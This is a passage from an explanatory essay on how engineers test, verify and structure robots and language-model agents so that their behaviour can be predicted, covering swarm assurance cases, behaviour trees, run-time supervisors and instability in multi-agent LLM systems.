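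If a run lasts 200 seconds, 30,000 runs take 69 days without a break. A simulator can do them much faster, but then the bound applies to the simulated robot. For small numbers of runs, the exact formula gives a slightly lower figure than 3/n, but five trials without a failure are still compatible with a robot that fails 45 per cent of the time.

The runs also have to be independent. A thousand runs on one map can't reveal a dangerous spot that exists only on another. Cutting a long run into short ones doesn't add evidence either, unless what happens in one part doesn't affect the next. If a trail of crumbs slowly became misleading, most of the short runs wouldn't show the problem.

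Failed tests are much more informative than passed ones. One collision proves that collisions can happen, even if the tester has no theory of how the agent works. It makes sense to look for failures where they seem most likely. But such a search can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because the tester deliberately chose difficult situations.

### When the design or the conditions change

The figure of 3/n applies only to the design that was tested. If an engineer then adds a subsystem, some of the evidence from the 30,000 clean runs may still apply, but only if there is an argument for why the change can't have affected it. That argument is hard to make for an agent whose subsystems interact through the world.

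Proofs also have to be redone after a change, with some exceptions. A requirement that something never happens still holds after any change that only removes possible steps from the model, because removing steps can't open a new path to the bad state. Deleting a rule, however, can add a step that was impossible before. If an engineer deletes the drop rule from the robot in the corridor, a loaded robot at the base no longer stops to unload, and the random rule sends it back out with its rock.

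Gordon studied agents that change their own plans while they work. The problem is more pressing for these agents because they have to be verified again before they can carry on. She proved that certain kinds of change always preserve certain kinds of requirement, so they need no new check. For other changes, she developed methods that recheck only what the change may have affected, which in one case was up to half a billion times faster than verifying the whole agent again. Her agents were small. In her main example, two rovers and a lander on another planet, each had two or three states. She also left out the basis on which the agents choose between actions, so the model includes very little about the world they act in.

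A change in the conditions of use can do as much damage as a change in the design. Suppose a robot fails once in 100,000 runs on a dry floor and once in 100 on a wet one. It will most likely complete 30,000 test runs on dry floors without failing. If 5 per cent of its runs in actual use are on wet floors, it will fail about once in 2,000 runs. That is five times the rate that the clean test record seemed to rule out, even though the statistics were correct for dry floors.

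### AERoS: an assurance case for a swarm

A developer with a few proofs, some simulations and a handful of physical trials still has to explain why this evidence, taken together, justifies using the robots. One way to do this is with an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. In *AERoS*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) proposed a process, adapted from existing guidance on machine learning, for building assurance cases for the emergent behaviour of robot swarms. They say the international standards for robots cover the safety of the individual machine, but not hazards that arise only at the level of the swarm.

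Their example is a cloakroom at a public event, where robots store guests' jackets and bring them back. The process has six stages:

| Stage | What the developers do | Example from the cloakroom |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | List the hazards of the whole swarm and describe its surroundings and purpose | Robots may block an important path |
| 2. Requirements | Turn the hazards into measurable limits, then review them and try them in simulation | Within 3 metres of a guest, a robot moves slower than 0.25 metres per second |
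| 3. Data | Decide which conditions to test and what to measure | A box counts as delivered only when all four of its feet are in the delivery zone |
| 4. Design | Write or evolve the rules for a single robot and test the swarm that results | Limit the robots' speed, or add a camera, to reduce collisions |
| 5. Verification | Choose a suitable method for each requirement | Simulation or physical tests for broken wheels, a probabilistic model for robots that stand still |
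| 6. Deployment | Install the rules on real robots, record where reality may differ from the tests, and test again | Begin in a closed-off storage area, with a way to shut down the whole swarm |

Each stage supplies one part of the argument, and developers go back to an earlier stage when they find a problem. The order of the stages is a practical answer to the "surprise me" objection, because developers set the limits on the swarm in stages 1 and 2, before they choose the rules for individual robots in stage 4. They may use any rules that keep the swarm within those limits.

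Some of the sample requirements show how hard it is to write good ones. One allows fewer than one high-speed collision per day of normal operation. Another says that such collisions may increase by less than 0.1 per cent when a tenth of the robots lose all communication. Nobody could ever find out whether the swarm meets this second requirement, because even at one collision a day, telling a rate of 1 from a rate of 1.001 by the usual statistical standards would take about 16 million days of operation under each condition.

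The requirements also state that the swarm has to work in a dry environment, and the simulations have to assume one. This is a legitimate way to limit the claim, but guests bring wet coats to a cloakroom when it rains, so the organizers would have to keep the floor dry or leave the robots switched off.

In 2023, AERoS was a plan for an assurance case with some sample entries. Abeywickrama and colleagues acknowledged that they had not yet worked through the entire process for any swarm.

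### The cloakroom robots in practice

A year later, much of the same team tried out part of the plan. In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) checked two of the cloakroom requirements with a model checker and two simulators, and also checked one of them with real robots. Five robots searched a room 3.7 metres square for three carriers, small platforms that hold the jackets, and took them to a zone along one wall. The robots moved at random and steered around obstacles.

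The main requirement was that no robot ever enter a red zone in front of the fire exit. The robots violated it in the formal model, in detailed simulation and in physical trials. The researchers ran 1,000 trials of 200 seconds in a simple simulator and used the averaged results to build a model for the model checker PRISM. PRISM returned a counterexample with a robot in the red zone at step 11 of 200. In ten trials with a more detailed simulator, a robot was in the zone for 46 seconds on average. In five trials with real robots, the average was 73 seconds.

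A rough calculation would have predicted this. The red zone takes up about 11 per cent of the floor. If five robots were scattered evenly at random, at least one would be in the zone 46 per cent of the time, or 91 seconds out of 200. The real figure was somewhat lower, plausibly because the robots started on the opposite side of the room. Nothing in their random search kept them away from the exit. One can assess a requirement like this without predicting any path, and in this case without a model checker.

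The formal analysis was more useful for a problem nobody had listed. In the simple simulator, the robots spent more time avoiding things than searching, picking up or dropping off. Abeywickrama and colleagues warn that such a swarm could enter a livelock, in which every robot is busy but no work gets done. They plan to give the avoidance states random time limits, similar to how one would fix two telephone features that keep calling each other at the same moment.

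If the swarm had passed, the result would have been harder to interpret. PRISM examines every run of its model, but the researchers had filled that model with averages from recorded simulations, so it was unlikely to contain a danger that the simulations had missed. The evidence from the real robots would have been five clean trials, and the tracking cameras lost sight of the robots for 10 to 21 per cent of the time, once for almost 23 seconds.

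Another difference between the levels is that a delivered carrier disappears immediately in the simple simulator but stays where it is in the detailed one. For the rock collectors, the same difference determined whether the swarm worked or got stuck on its first delivery. Here it seems to have done no harm, but an engineer who had used only the simple simulator could not have known that.

The researchers suggest placing a radio beacon at the fire exit and changing the robots to avoid it. They would then have to repeat the whole exercise, because robots that avoid one corner may get in each other's way elsewhere.

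### Machine-written proofs about software

Formal proofs about real software used to take experts years, so they were practical for few projects. That changed considerably in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used the language model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

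The proofs concern small programs that Google's OSS-Fuzz project uses to test each library with many unusual inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that for 239 such programs, every input under 64 megabytes is proved to lead to a normal exit, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs cover all of these inputs, while ordinary testing tries only some of them and its results are subject to the 3/n bound.

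The proofs are no less trustworthy because a language model wrote them. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that a small, separately verified program checks each proof and rejects invalid ones, so if the model produces nonsense, it just has to try again. This check matters because Claude wrote a billion lines of proof for the project, according to *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026).

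The checker can't establish whether the proven statement is the right one. Anthropic's proofs hold for a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, and they would be of no use for a chip that departs from the model. Keles remarks that formally verified systems can still have bugs. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in that part remaining difficult, but their argument is sound.

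Proving how an agent will behave is especially hard for robots, because no manual describes a hillside the way one describes a processor. Claude could presumably prove that the rock collectors' program never crashes, but that proof would not rule out a robot lifting and dropping the same rock forever.

Proofs that take less work may help most after a design changes. Engineers have tended to avoid altering a verified system because they would have to redo the proofs. If a machine can do that overnight, an engineer can add a subsystem to a robot and find out which old contracts no longer hold. The engineer would still have to measure whether the arm reaches into the base.

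## Can the subsystems be arranged so that the whole is easier to predict?

An engineer can make an agent easier to check by changing how its subsystems are connected, before testing it or proving anything about it. Robot builders have tried several arrangements. Each rules out some interactions but reduces the agent's flexibility or performance. None can rule out all interactions, because the subsystems still share one body and one world.

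### Layers that advise, and parts that detect their own failures

In the robots Tooth and Rocky III, higher layers advised lower ones instead of replacing their commands. Gat describes how this worked in a later robot, Alfred. Alfred's lowest level turned away from an obstacle on one side. If there was none, it drove straight ahead or towards a heading supplied by a higher level. A bad heading could waste time, but it could not stop Alfred from avoiding obstacles.

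Alfred had a three-layer architecture, a design that at least three research groups arrived at more or less independently around 1991. Gat explains the division by what each part stores:

| Part | What it stores | What it does | Example from Alfred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Almost nothing, and only briefly | Links sensors to motors in a fast loop | Follows a wall |
| Sequencer | Memories of the past | Chooses which behaviour the controller runs | Tries three possible exits in turn |
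| Planner | Predictions about the future | Carries out slow searches | Finds a route through a maze |

Gat keeps stored information out of the controller where possible, because it can become false without the robot detecting the change. Anything the controller does store must expire after a fixed time, which limits how long an error in it can last.

Gat also requires each behaviour in the controller to detect its own failures, so that the sequencer can try something else. In wall following, for example, a sonar pulse that hits a smooth wall at a shallow angle bounces away, and the wall suddenly seems distant. A simple program would turn towards the wall and drive into it. Alfred rejected any reading much larger than the last known distance and returned to its last reliable heading. If it travelled 2 metres without a valid reading, it stopped.

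The rest of the program therefore had to handle only two outcomes: the robot was following a wall, or it had stopped. With such reports, the arm of Herbert, the can-collecting robot, could have waited for the can finder to succeed instead of starting whenever the wheels stopped.

At a 1993 robot contest, the robot Alfred came second in escaping from a cluttered office. It was also the only robot to complete a coffee delivery in a maze, although somebody had to tell it when it was near the coffeepot. One person wrote all the code for the contest in three days, which suggests that the parts were easy to recombine, but the evidence is one success reported by a developer of the architecture.

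The boundaries between the layers were also hard to maintain. Alfred's reaction to a collision belonged in the sequencer under Gat's rules. But the robot detected collisions from its motor current, and by then the drive mechanism was already under strain, so the reaction went into the faster controller. Gat had designed a programming language to enforce the rules, but found that it also hindered legitimate code and went back to ordinary languages and "a little self-discipline". So an engineer who reads that a robot has three layers can't assume that its code keeps them separate.

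### Letting fewer subsystems compete

Hierarchy and sequence limit how many subsystems can compete for control at once. In a hierarchy, the agent first chooses a group of subsystems and then chooses within that group. In a sequence, the order is fixed, so only the next step can act. Forty subsystems that all compete form 780 pairs. If an engineer divides them into five groups of eight, there are 10 pairs of groups and 140 pairs within groups, or 150 in total.

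The usual objection is that such an agent misses things outside its current activity. In *Cross-Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture*, Bryson gives the example of a hungry dog that passes a dropped sandwich on its way to the kitchen. If it could consider only the steps of going to the kitchen, it would walk on. Bryson's answer is to add a parallel monitor that can interrupt the current activity. Bryson also finds that four traditions of agent design had all moved towards modules, hierarchical choice and parallel monitoring. Bryson treats this as evidence that the combination works, but concedes that a useless feature can also spread if it belongs to a successful design.

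*Hierarchy and sequence vs full parallelism in action selection* tests the idea directly. Bryson used Toby Tyrrell's simulated world, in which a small male animal has to find food and water, escape predators, avoid other hazards, groom, sleep in its den and find mates. It usually misperceives anything that isn't right next to it. Its score is the number of times it mates in its life.

In Tyrrell's own controller, every element is active all the time and adds its weight to the actions it favours, and the animal performs the action with the most support. This allows compromises that serve several needs at once. Bryson's controller, Edmund, checks a short list of drives in order of priority at every step and then follows a single branch of the plan for the drive it has selected. The table gives the average number of matings:

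| World | Edmund | Parallel | Edmund, scarce food | Parallel, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Altered visibility | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Poorer memory for places | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
| Altered movement and energy use | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

Edmund outperformed the parallel controller in three of Tyrrell's four original worlds and did clearly worse in the fourth. Its overall advantage across the four was not statistically significant. When food was scarce, Edmund did much better, averaging about 8.3 matings to the other's 6.1. It was also far simpler, with 26 thresholds compared with the parallel controller's 264 weights.

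Bryson designed Edmund and tuned it for this test by trying 4,400 random combinations of six thresholds and keeping the best, which raised the score by 25 per cent. The results are therefore good evidence that a simple hierarchy can perform as well as a fully parallel controller, but weaker evidence that it is better.

They also measure success, not predictability, and Bryson's account of the development is more informative about the latter. The animal spent too much time in shelter, so Bryson reduced its preference for shelter. It then wandered so far that it could no longer find its den at nightfall, and Bryson had to add a rule that sent it towards home when it was getting lost. Results varied so much that Bryson needed about 800 runs to judge each addition. The hierarchy made the controller smaller, but Bryson still had to run it to find out what a change would do.

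### A central switch

Even with a hierarchy, the agent needs a way to choose between competing subsystems. One option is to let every subsystem inhibit every other, which takes n(n − 1) one-way connections for n subsystems. Another is a central switch with one connection from each subsystem and one back to it, which takes only 2n. With forty subsystems, the first design needs 1,560 connections and the second needs 80. Adding another subsystem then takes 80 more connections in the first design and 2 more in the second.

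In *Layered Control Architectures in Robots and Vertebrates*, Prescott, Redgrave and Gurney (1999) take this comparison from earlier work and argue that vertebrate brains contain such a switch. They say it is the basal ganglia, a group of structures at the base of the forebrain and in the midbrain. On their account, the basal ganglia constantly inhibit the systems that move the body. Many brain systems that can produce movement compete for control by sending signals to the basal ganglia. The strongest signal lifts the inhibition from one movement and leaves it in place for the others.

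For an engineer, the main attraction of a separate switch is that selection can be modified without changing the behaviours, and the behaviours without changing selection. When selection results from subsystems inhibiting one another, improving one behaviour may also alter which behaviour wins. Prescott and his colleagues also list what a good switch should do. A small lead should settle the contest quickly, losing subsystems should not distort the winner's actions, and the winner should keep control at a slightly lower level of input than it needed to win. Without that last property, two closely matched subsystems could take control from each other many times a second.

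The evidence comes from anatomy and the effects of damage, so it supports a claim about brains more than one about robots. It also illustrates how a fault in a central switch can affect everything the agent does. Researchers link the basal ganglia to Parkinson's disease, in which people have difficulty starting movements, and to Huntington's disease, in which they move too much. Another drawback is that the designer has to express all bids on a single scale, and so decide in advance how much hunger outweighs a given level of danger.

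A central switch can't stop subsystems from affecting each other through the world either. The rock collectors' priority order is such a switch, and they can still lift and drop the same rock forever.

### Behaviour trees

Behaviour trees combine hierarchy, sequence and failure reports in one notation. Game developers devised them to control computer characters, and roboticists later adopted them. In the standard form, described in *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017), the root sends out a signal called a tick at a regular rate. The tick travels down to the leaves, which are conditions to test or actions to perform. Each part that receives a tick returns "success", "failure" or "running". An action returns "running" while it is under way, but a condition returns only "success" or "failure".

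Two kinds of node do most of the work:

- A sequence node ticks its children in order for as long as they succeed. If one returns failure or running, the node stops there and returns the same value. It returns success if all of them succeed.
- A fallback node ticks its children in order for as long as they fail. If one returns success or running, the node stops there and returns the same value. It returns failure if all of them fail.

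The rules for a rock collector working alone, including the repair that stops it from picking up delivered rocks, become this tree:

- Fallback
  - Sequence: obstacle detected? Then change direction
  - Sequence: carrying a sample? Then fallback:
    - Sequence: at the base? Then drop the sample
    - Go up the gradient
  - Sequence: sample detected? Away from the base? Then pick it up
  - Move randomly

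When there is no obstacle nearby, the first branch fails and the tick moves on:

| Situation | Carrying branch | Pick-up branch | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty-handed, no sample detected | Failure | Failure | Move randomly |
| Empty-handed, sample detected away from the base | Failure | Running | Pick it up |
| Carrying, away from the base | Running | Not ticked | Go up the gradient |
| Carrying, at the base | Running | Not ticked | Drop the sample |
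| Empty-handed at the base, delivered sample detected | Failure | Failure | Move randomly |

The tree makes the same choices as the list of rules but is easier to read. It checks in one place whether the robot is carrying a sample, so nothing inside that branch has to check again. If the sample slips out of the gripper, the check fails at the next tick and the robot starts searching again, even though the tree has no specific rule for dropped samples.

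But the notation doesn't prevent the loop at the base, so the engineer still has to think of the condition "away from the base?".

The same tree diagram can also represent different behaviour. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) distinguishes a sequence that resumes at the running child from a reactive sequence, which restarts from its first child at every tick. If the carrying branch used the first kind, a robot that lost its sample would walk all the way home with an empty gripper. The reactive kind avoids this by repeatedly testing its conditions, which Colledanchise and Ögren note can be resource-intensive or even infeasible. They add that a tree has no advantage over a simpler design when the robot's surroundings are fully predictable.

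### Replacing part of a tree

*Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems* (2026) describes each subtree as a component that engineers can develop, test, replace and reuse independently. What Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2020), in *On modularity in reactive control architectures, with an application to formal verification*, proved is more limited. Suppose an engineer has shown that a tree meets a requirement, using a statement of what each action guarantees. The requirement still holds after the engineer replaces a subtree if two conditions are met:

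1. The new subtree returns success and failure in exactly the same states of the world as the old one.
2. The new subtree guarantees at least everything that the old one did.

The engineer has to check only the new subtree, because the rest of the tree selects its actions under the same conditions as before.

If an engineer replaces the random movement with a search in widening spirals, the proof that a delivered rock stays at the base still holds, because both behaviors always return "running" and guarantee that the robot leaves rocks alone. The proof doesn't cover the robot's path, its average search time or how often it meets other robots, so these may all change.

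Suppose the engineer replaces the pick-up branch with one that detects rocks further away. The new branch fails in fewer states than the old one, which breaks the first condition, so the engineer has to check the tree again. The engineer could then find that a robot just outside the base can reach in and take a rock. If a mechanic instead fits a better sensor without touching the program, the same danger arises, but the tree looks unchanged, so nobody has a reason to check it.

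Even when every part works, the order of the parts can also cause a fault. Biggar and colleagues designed a controller for a solar-powered drone that has to photograph a target without ever being in the air with an empty battery or flying low in a storm. Their first version checked the weather before the battery. A verification program found that a drone with a low battery in windy weather could climb to avoid the wind and run out of power. Checking the battery first solved this, but then the drone could land to recharge and never take off again. Biggar and colleagues had to add another action before the controller met all the requirements.

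The theorem covers only part of what engineers call a behaviour tree. Biggar and his colleagues left out parallel nodes, which tick several children at once, because concurrency raises complex questions. They also assume that choosing an action takes negligible time. Heavy use of parallel nodes brings back many of the interactions the tree was supposed to remove.

Newer tools reduce the work of checking. *BehaVerify* (2026) presents a program that formally verifies behaviour trees. *Correct-by-Construction Behavior Tree Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) generates the tree from requirements with time limits, using a different type of subtree for each kind of requirement. For example, the subtree for reaching a goal by a deadline returns failure once the deadline has passed, the kind of failure report Gat asked for.

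### Run-time supervisors

A sequence node can also protect an agent from its more complicated parts. Colledanchise and Ögren describe a robot that checks whether its battery is above 20 per cent before it continues its main task, and otherwise recharges. Whatever the main task involves, the robot will not run out of power as long as it stays close enough to the charger to reach it on a 20 per cent charge. In its simplest form, this robot charges to just over 20 per cent, works for a moment and goes back to charging. Making it charge until the battery is full fixes this, and gives charging the persistence that Prescott and colleagues want from a good switch.

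The Simplex architecture extends this idea to whole controllers. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the safe controller only has to keep the system safe or bring it back to safety; it doesn't have to be able to do the agent's job.

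Suppose a rock collector works near a cliff. It drives at v = 0.5 metres per second, takes t = 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at a = 0.5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

vt + v²/(2a) = 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 metres

If the monitor starts the brakes whenever the edge is within 40 centimetres, the robot stops in time. This calculation doesn't depend on the rules for collecting rocks, so an engineer can add any number of subsystems without repeating it, provided that none of the subsystems can interfere with the monitor, its sensor or the brakes. Of the remedies in this section, this one deals most directly with the problem of a growing number of subsystems.

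The guarantee still depends on the ground. On loose gravel that halves its braking, the robot needs 60 centimetres to stop and goes over the edge. A cautious engineer could set the limit at 65 centimetres, but then the robot could never collect a rock closer to the edge than that. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) describe this trade-off more generally in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. The high-performance controller may operate only in states from which the safe controller is certified to recover, and a more cautious certificate covers fewer states. They expand the set of permitted states by calculating the safe region for the current context and switching between several safe controllers. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) mentions an earlier design in which the safe controller sends information to the complex one to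 reduce unnecessary takeovers.

Supervisors respond only to conditions that someone has listed and that the sensors can detect. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work of this kind concentrates on dangers such as collisions or leaving the road, rather than on whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. Similarly, a rock-collecting robot's cliff monitor would not detect that the robot was lifting and dropping the same rock all day.

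The agent also needs a safe action to switch to. *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to place an item and makes an emergency stop when a forklift puts it at risk. But stopping is not always possible or safe. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a cloakroom robot that stops in front of the fire exit violates its most important requirement.

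### When the designer's division is the problem

Most of these arrangements rely on a designer to divide the task into parts. Nolfi (1996), in *Using emergent modularity to develop control systems for mobile robots*, found that the designer may divide the task poorly. The robot in this experiment had to clear five small cylinders from a walled arena by picking them up and dropping them over the wall.

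Nolfi compared five designs for the neural network that controlled the robot. In one, the designer had divided the network into one module for when the gripper was empty and another for when it was full. In another, each of the four outputs (left wheel, right wheel, pick up and release) had two competing modules, and the designer didn't specify what either was for. The other three designs had no such modules. For each design, Nolfi ran simulated evolution ten times, for 1,000 generations each time, to set the strengths of the connections.

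At the end of the simulated evolution, only the simplest design was significantly worse than the others. The designs differed more on the real robot, where seven of the ten networks with undefined modules cleared the arena without a mistake. Only one or two networks of each other design did so, including the design with the designer's division.

With ten networks per design, a difference of seven successes to two is just short of statistical significance by the usual standard, although the other four designs together had at most eight successes out of forty. The most successful design also had about twice as many adjustable connections as the hand-divided one, which may explain part of its advantage. Nolfi tested only one hand-designed division, which he calls arbitrary though apparently the most reasonable.

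But his explanation is plausible. A robot with an empty gripper should approach cylinders and avoid walls, and one with a full gripper should do the reverse. But its sensors can distinguish a cylinder from a wall in only a few positions. In all other positions, it should react the same way whether the gripper is empty or full, so a network divided by gripper state has to learn that reaction twice.

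The modules that evolved did not match any behaviour an observer would name. In one of the most successful networks, only the right wheel used both of its modules, and both took part in searching, approaching, avoiding and carrying. Nolfi could still work out single reactions by sorting the robot's possible sensor readings into 14,400 cases and mapping what the motors would do in each. But an engineer who wanted this robot to keep further from walls would find no wall-avoiding module to edit, and would probably have to run the evolution again.

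## Do systems assembled from language-model agents have the same difficulty?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as searching the web or editing a file, and receives the result before choosing the next. Like Nolfi's evolved networks, the model has no separate module for each behaviour that an engineer could edit. Many current systems combine several agents, which send each other messages and work on the same files. The agents can therefore override, block and mislead each other, much as a robot's subsystems can.

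However, the parts are far more complex than Brooks's modules or Wooldridge's rules. A language model learns in training when to take one action or another, so nobody has written those conditions down. Its choices are also often random, so an engineer can't fully predict even one agent working alone.

The model's supplier may also replace it with a new version. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that this can fundamentally change how a whole system behaves, and calls for retesting every updated agent. Brooks, by contrast, could build on a finished layer because nobody altered it afterwards.

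In some ways these systems are easier to follow than a robot. The agents usually write their messages in ordinary language, which people can read. Many systems also have a central agent that hands out the work, so they are not purely bottom-up designs.

### Variation before any interaction

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every candidate token a score, and a setting called the temperature controls how often the program picks a candidate other than the top one. Even at temperature 0, when the program always picks the top one, repeated runs can differ because the hardware doesn't always carry out the calculation in exactly the same way. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) describes regions of input where rounding errors leave a model's output unchanged and others where the output is extremely sensitive to them.

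Average success rates hide much of this variation. According to *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), two runs of the same web agent can have nearly the same success rate but differ on many individual tasks. The paper therefore also reports how many tasks the agent solves in at least one of three runs, and how many it solves in all three. Suppose one agent always solves the same 60 per cent of tasks, while another has a 60 per cent chance of solving each task in each run. Both average 60 per cent, but over three runs the second solves about 94 per cent of tasks at least once and only about 22 per cent every time.

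To measure how much of the variation comes from the model itself, experimenters have to hold everything else constant. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) does this with ten simulated tools that always return the same result for the same request.

Agents' results tend to vary more on longer tasks. In *ARIA* (2026), an agent tested the screens of a car's infotainment system, running six scenarios five times each. Scenarios with one to three navigation steps gave the same result every time, while those with more than seven were less stable. The variation was fairly harmless, because the agent never reached contradictory verdicts. Some runs ended in an error before reaching a verdict, which a user would notice.

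Variation in a single model's output can also look like an effect of the system's design. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a group of agents that suggests rare diseases a patient may have. One agent ranks the diseases, and others then check the result or write it up. The researchers removed these later agents one at a time and reran the system on 624 patients. None of the removed agents could affect the ranking, but the share of patients whose correct disease was ranked first still shifted by up to 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 patients. Each rerun had called the ranking agent again at a temperature of 0.3, which produced slightly different scores. Someone who didn't know how the agents were connected might have concluded that the agent that writes up the results was making the ranking worse.

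A developer can look for the point where two runs diverge. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) reports on a company's question-answering system that received each of 739 questions ten times. The paper traces each difference between runs to the program step where it began. It attributes the differences to the model's random choices, but concedes that some may come from the hardware and software running the model.

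### The same agents with and without contact

To find out what interaction adds, an experimenter must run the same agents on the same task with and without it. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) came closest to this by copying the design of Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs.

Each agent saw 48 song titles, chose four, read the lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. For each of 13 models, the researchers set up 17 separate worlds. One world had 1,440 agents, who chose without any information about each other. Eight more had 720 agents each, who could see how many recommendations each song already had. The last eight worlds also listed the most recommended songs first.

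Without the counts, each song got nearly the same share of the recommendations from two randomly assigned groups of 720 agents. For every model, the eight parallel worlds ended up with different hits when the counts were included. The recommendations of the first 30 agents usually predicted a song's later success better than its popularity in the world without counts did.

Individual agents made random choices in all of these worlds. When they chose independently, their random differences cancelled out in the total, but when they could see the counts, early chance differences influenced every later agent. Comparing no counts with counts in random order therefore separates the effect of interaction from the variation of a single model. Like the rock collectors' crumbs, the counts let each agent influence the next without sending it a message.

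The counts affected more capable models less. The ratio of unpredictability with counts to unpredictability without them fell as a model's score on a general capability index rose, with a rank correlation of about −0.7. The most capable models in the experiment, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are no longer the strongest available, so current models may herd less on a task this simple. But lower sensitivity to the counts did not guarantee recovery from a bad start. In the human experiment, popularity moved closer to the songs' independent appeal over time in 15 of 16 worlds. Among the language models, it moved closer in some cases and further away in others, and when the most popular songs came first, the average change was close to zero.

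### Committees that drift apart

In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) studied committees of five agents that discuss a policy question for 20 rounds and then choose one of three options. They ran the committees on their own hardware and removed every source of randomness, so exact reruns were identical. They then wrote 20 versions of each question, including rephrasings and formatting changes, with the same facts, numbers and options. Across these versions, the committees' preferences moved apart as the discussions went on, and the final decision often changed.

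Rewording the question sometimes changed the decision even when each agent judged it once, on its own. In many scenarios, though not all, fewer rewordings did so than after a discussion, especially in the most sensitive scenarios. Shimao and his colleagues conclude that deliberation is an important amplifier of instability but not its only source. When they reduced the number of earlier arguments that agents could see from 15 to 3, the discussions diverged more slowly in all four scenarios they tried, which also suggests that feedback between agents was part of the cause.

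They also ran committees through commercial providers at temperature 0, repeating identical instructions. For each type of committee they estimated the rate at which differences between runs grew per round, a figure similar to a Lyapunov exponent. The last column converts their rates for one scenario into total growth:

| Committee | Growth rate per round | Growth of differences from round 3 to round 20 |
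|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.022 | 1.5 times |
| One model, assigned roles | 0.054 | 2.5 times |
| Mixed models, no roles | 0.095 | 5 times |
| Mixed models, assigned roles | 0.052 | 2.4 times |

Assigning roles made the one-model committee less stable but the mixed committee more stable. An engineer who had tested roles only on one-model committees would have predicted the wrong effect on mixed ones. These runs include random variation from the providers, so they show the discussion's effect less clearly than the controlled runs do.

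A follow-up study shows how a difference can start. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) altered a model's internal state while it was writing at temperature 0. When the two best candidates for a token had nearly equal scores, the text changed within the next ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials (11.8 per cent). When the best candidate had a clear lead, the text changed in none of 2,560 trials. Some of the alterations were very large, and excluding the two largest sizes lowers the 11.8 per cent to 3.7 per cent. Choosing a token thus involves a threshold, like the distance at which a robot's obstacle rule fires, and a long discussion contains thousands of these choices.

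The researchers then followed 15 of the changed texts through the rest of the discussion. All 15 left a lasting difference in the wording, but only three led to a different final decision. The researchers chose these cases because the text had changed, so the figures don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. They also didn't make the same alterations to a single agent writing at similar length, so the results don't establish whether a committee amplifies them more than one agent would.

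An agent can also behave in a new way because it receives messages, even without feedback. Li, Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, connected two identical copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. One copy sent messages and ignored the replies. One category of output rose from about 4 per cent in either copy alone to about 25 per cent in the copy that received the messages. A recording of messages from a third copy had a similar effect. Tests of each copy alone would have missed this, as can happen with a robot's layers. GPT-2 is far weaker than current models, so we can infer little about them from the size of the effect.

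### When do more agents help?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment close to the controlled test that nobody ran on layered robots. The experiment compared one agent with four kinds of group, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, for a total of 260 configurations. The tools, instructions and total computing budget stayed the same. In independent groups, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. Centralized groups had a coordinator, decentralized groups debated as equals, and hybrid groups combined coordination with debate.

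The table shows five of the six sets of tasks. The last two columns give the change in success relative to the single agent:

| Task | Success of one agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% (centralized) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% (decentralized) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% (decentralized) | −11% (independent) |
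| Software repair | 52.2% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

Financial analysis is easy to divide, because one agent can read company filings while another reads the news. The Minecraft tasks are short chains of steps that depend on each other. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stones and crafted the wall. A centralized group assigned one agent to find the recipe and another to check supplies that all the agents could already see.

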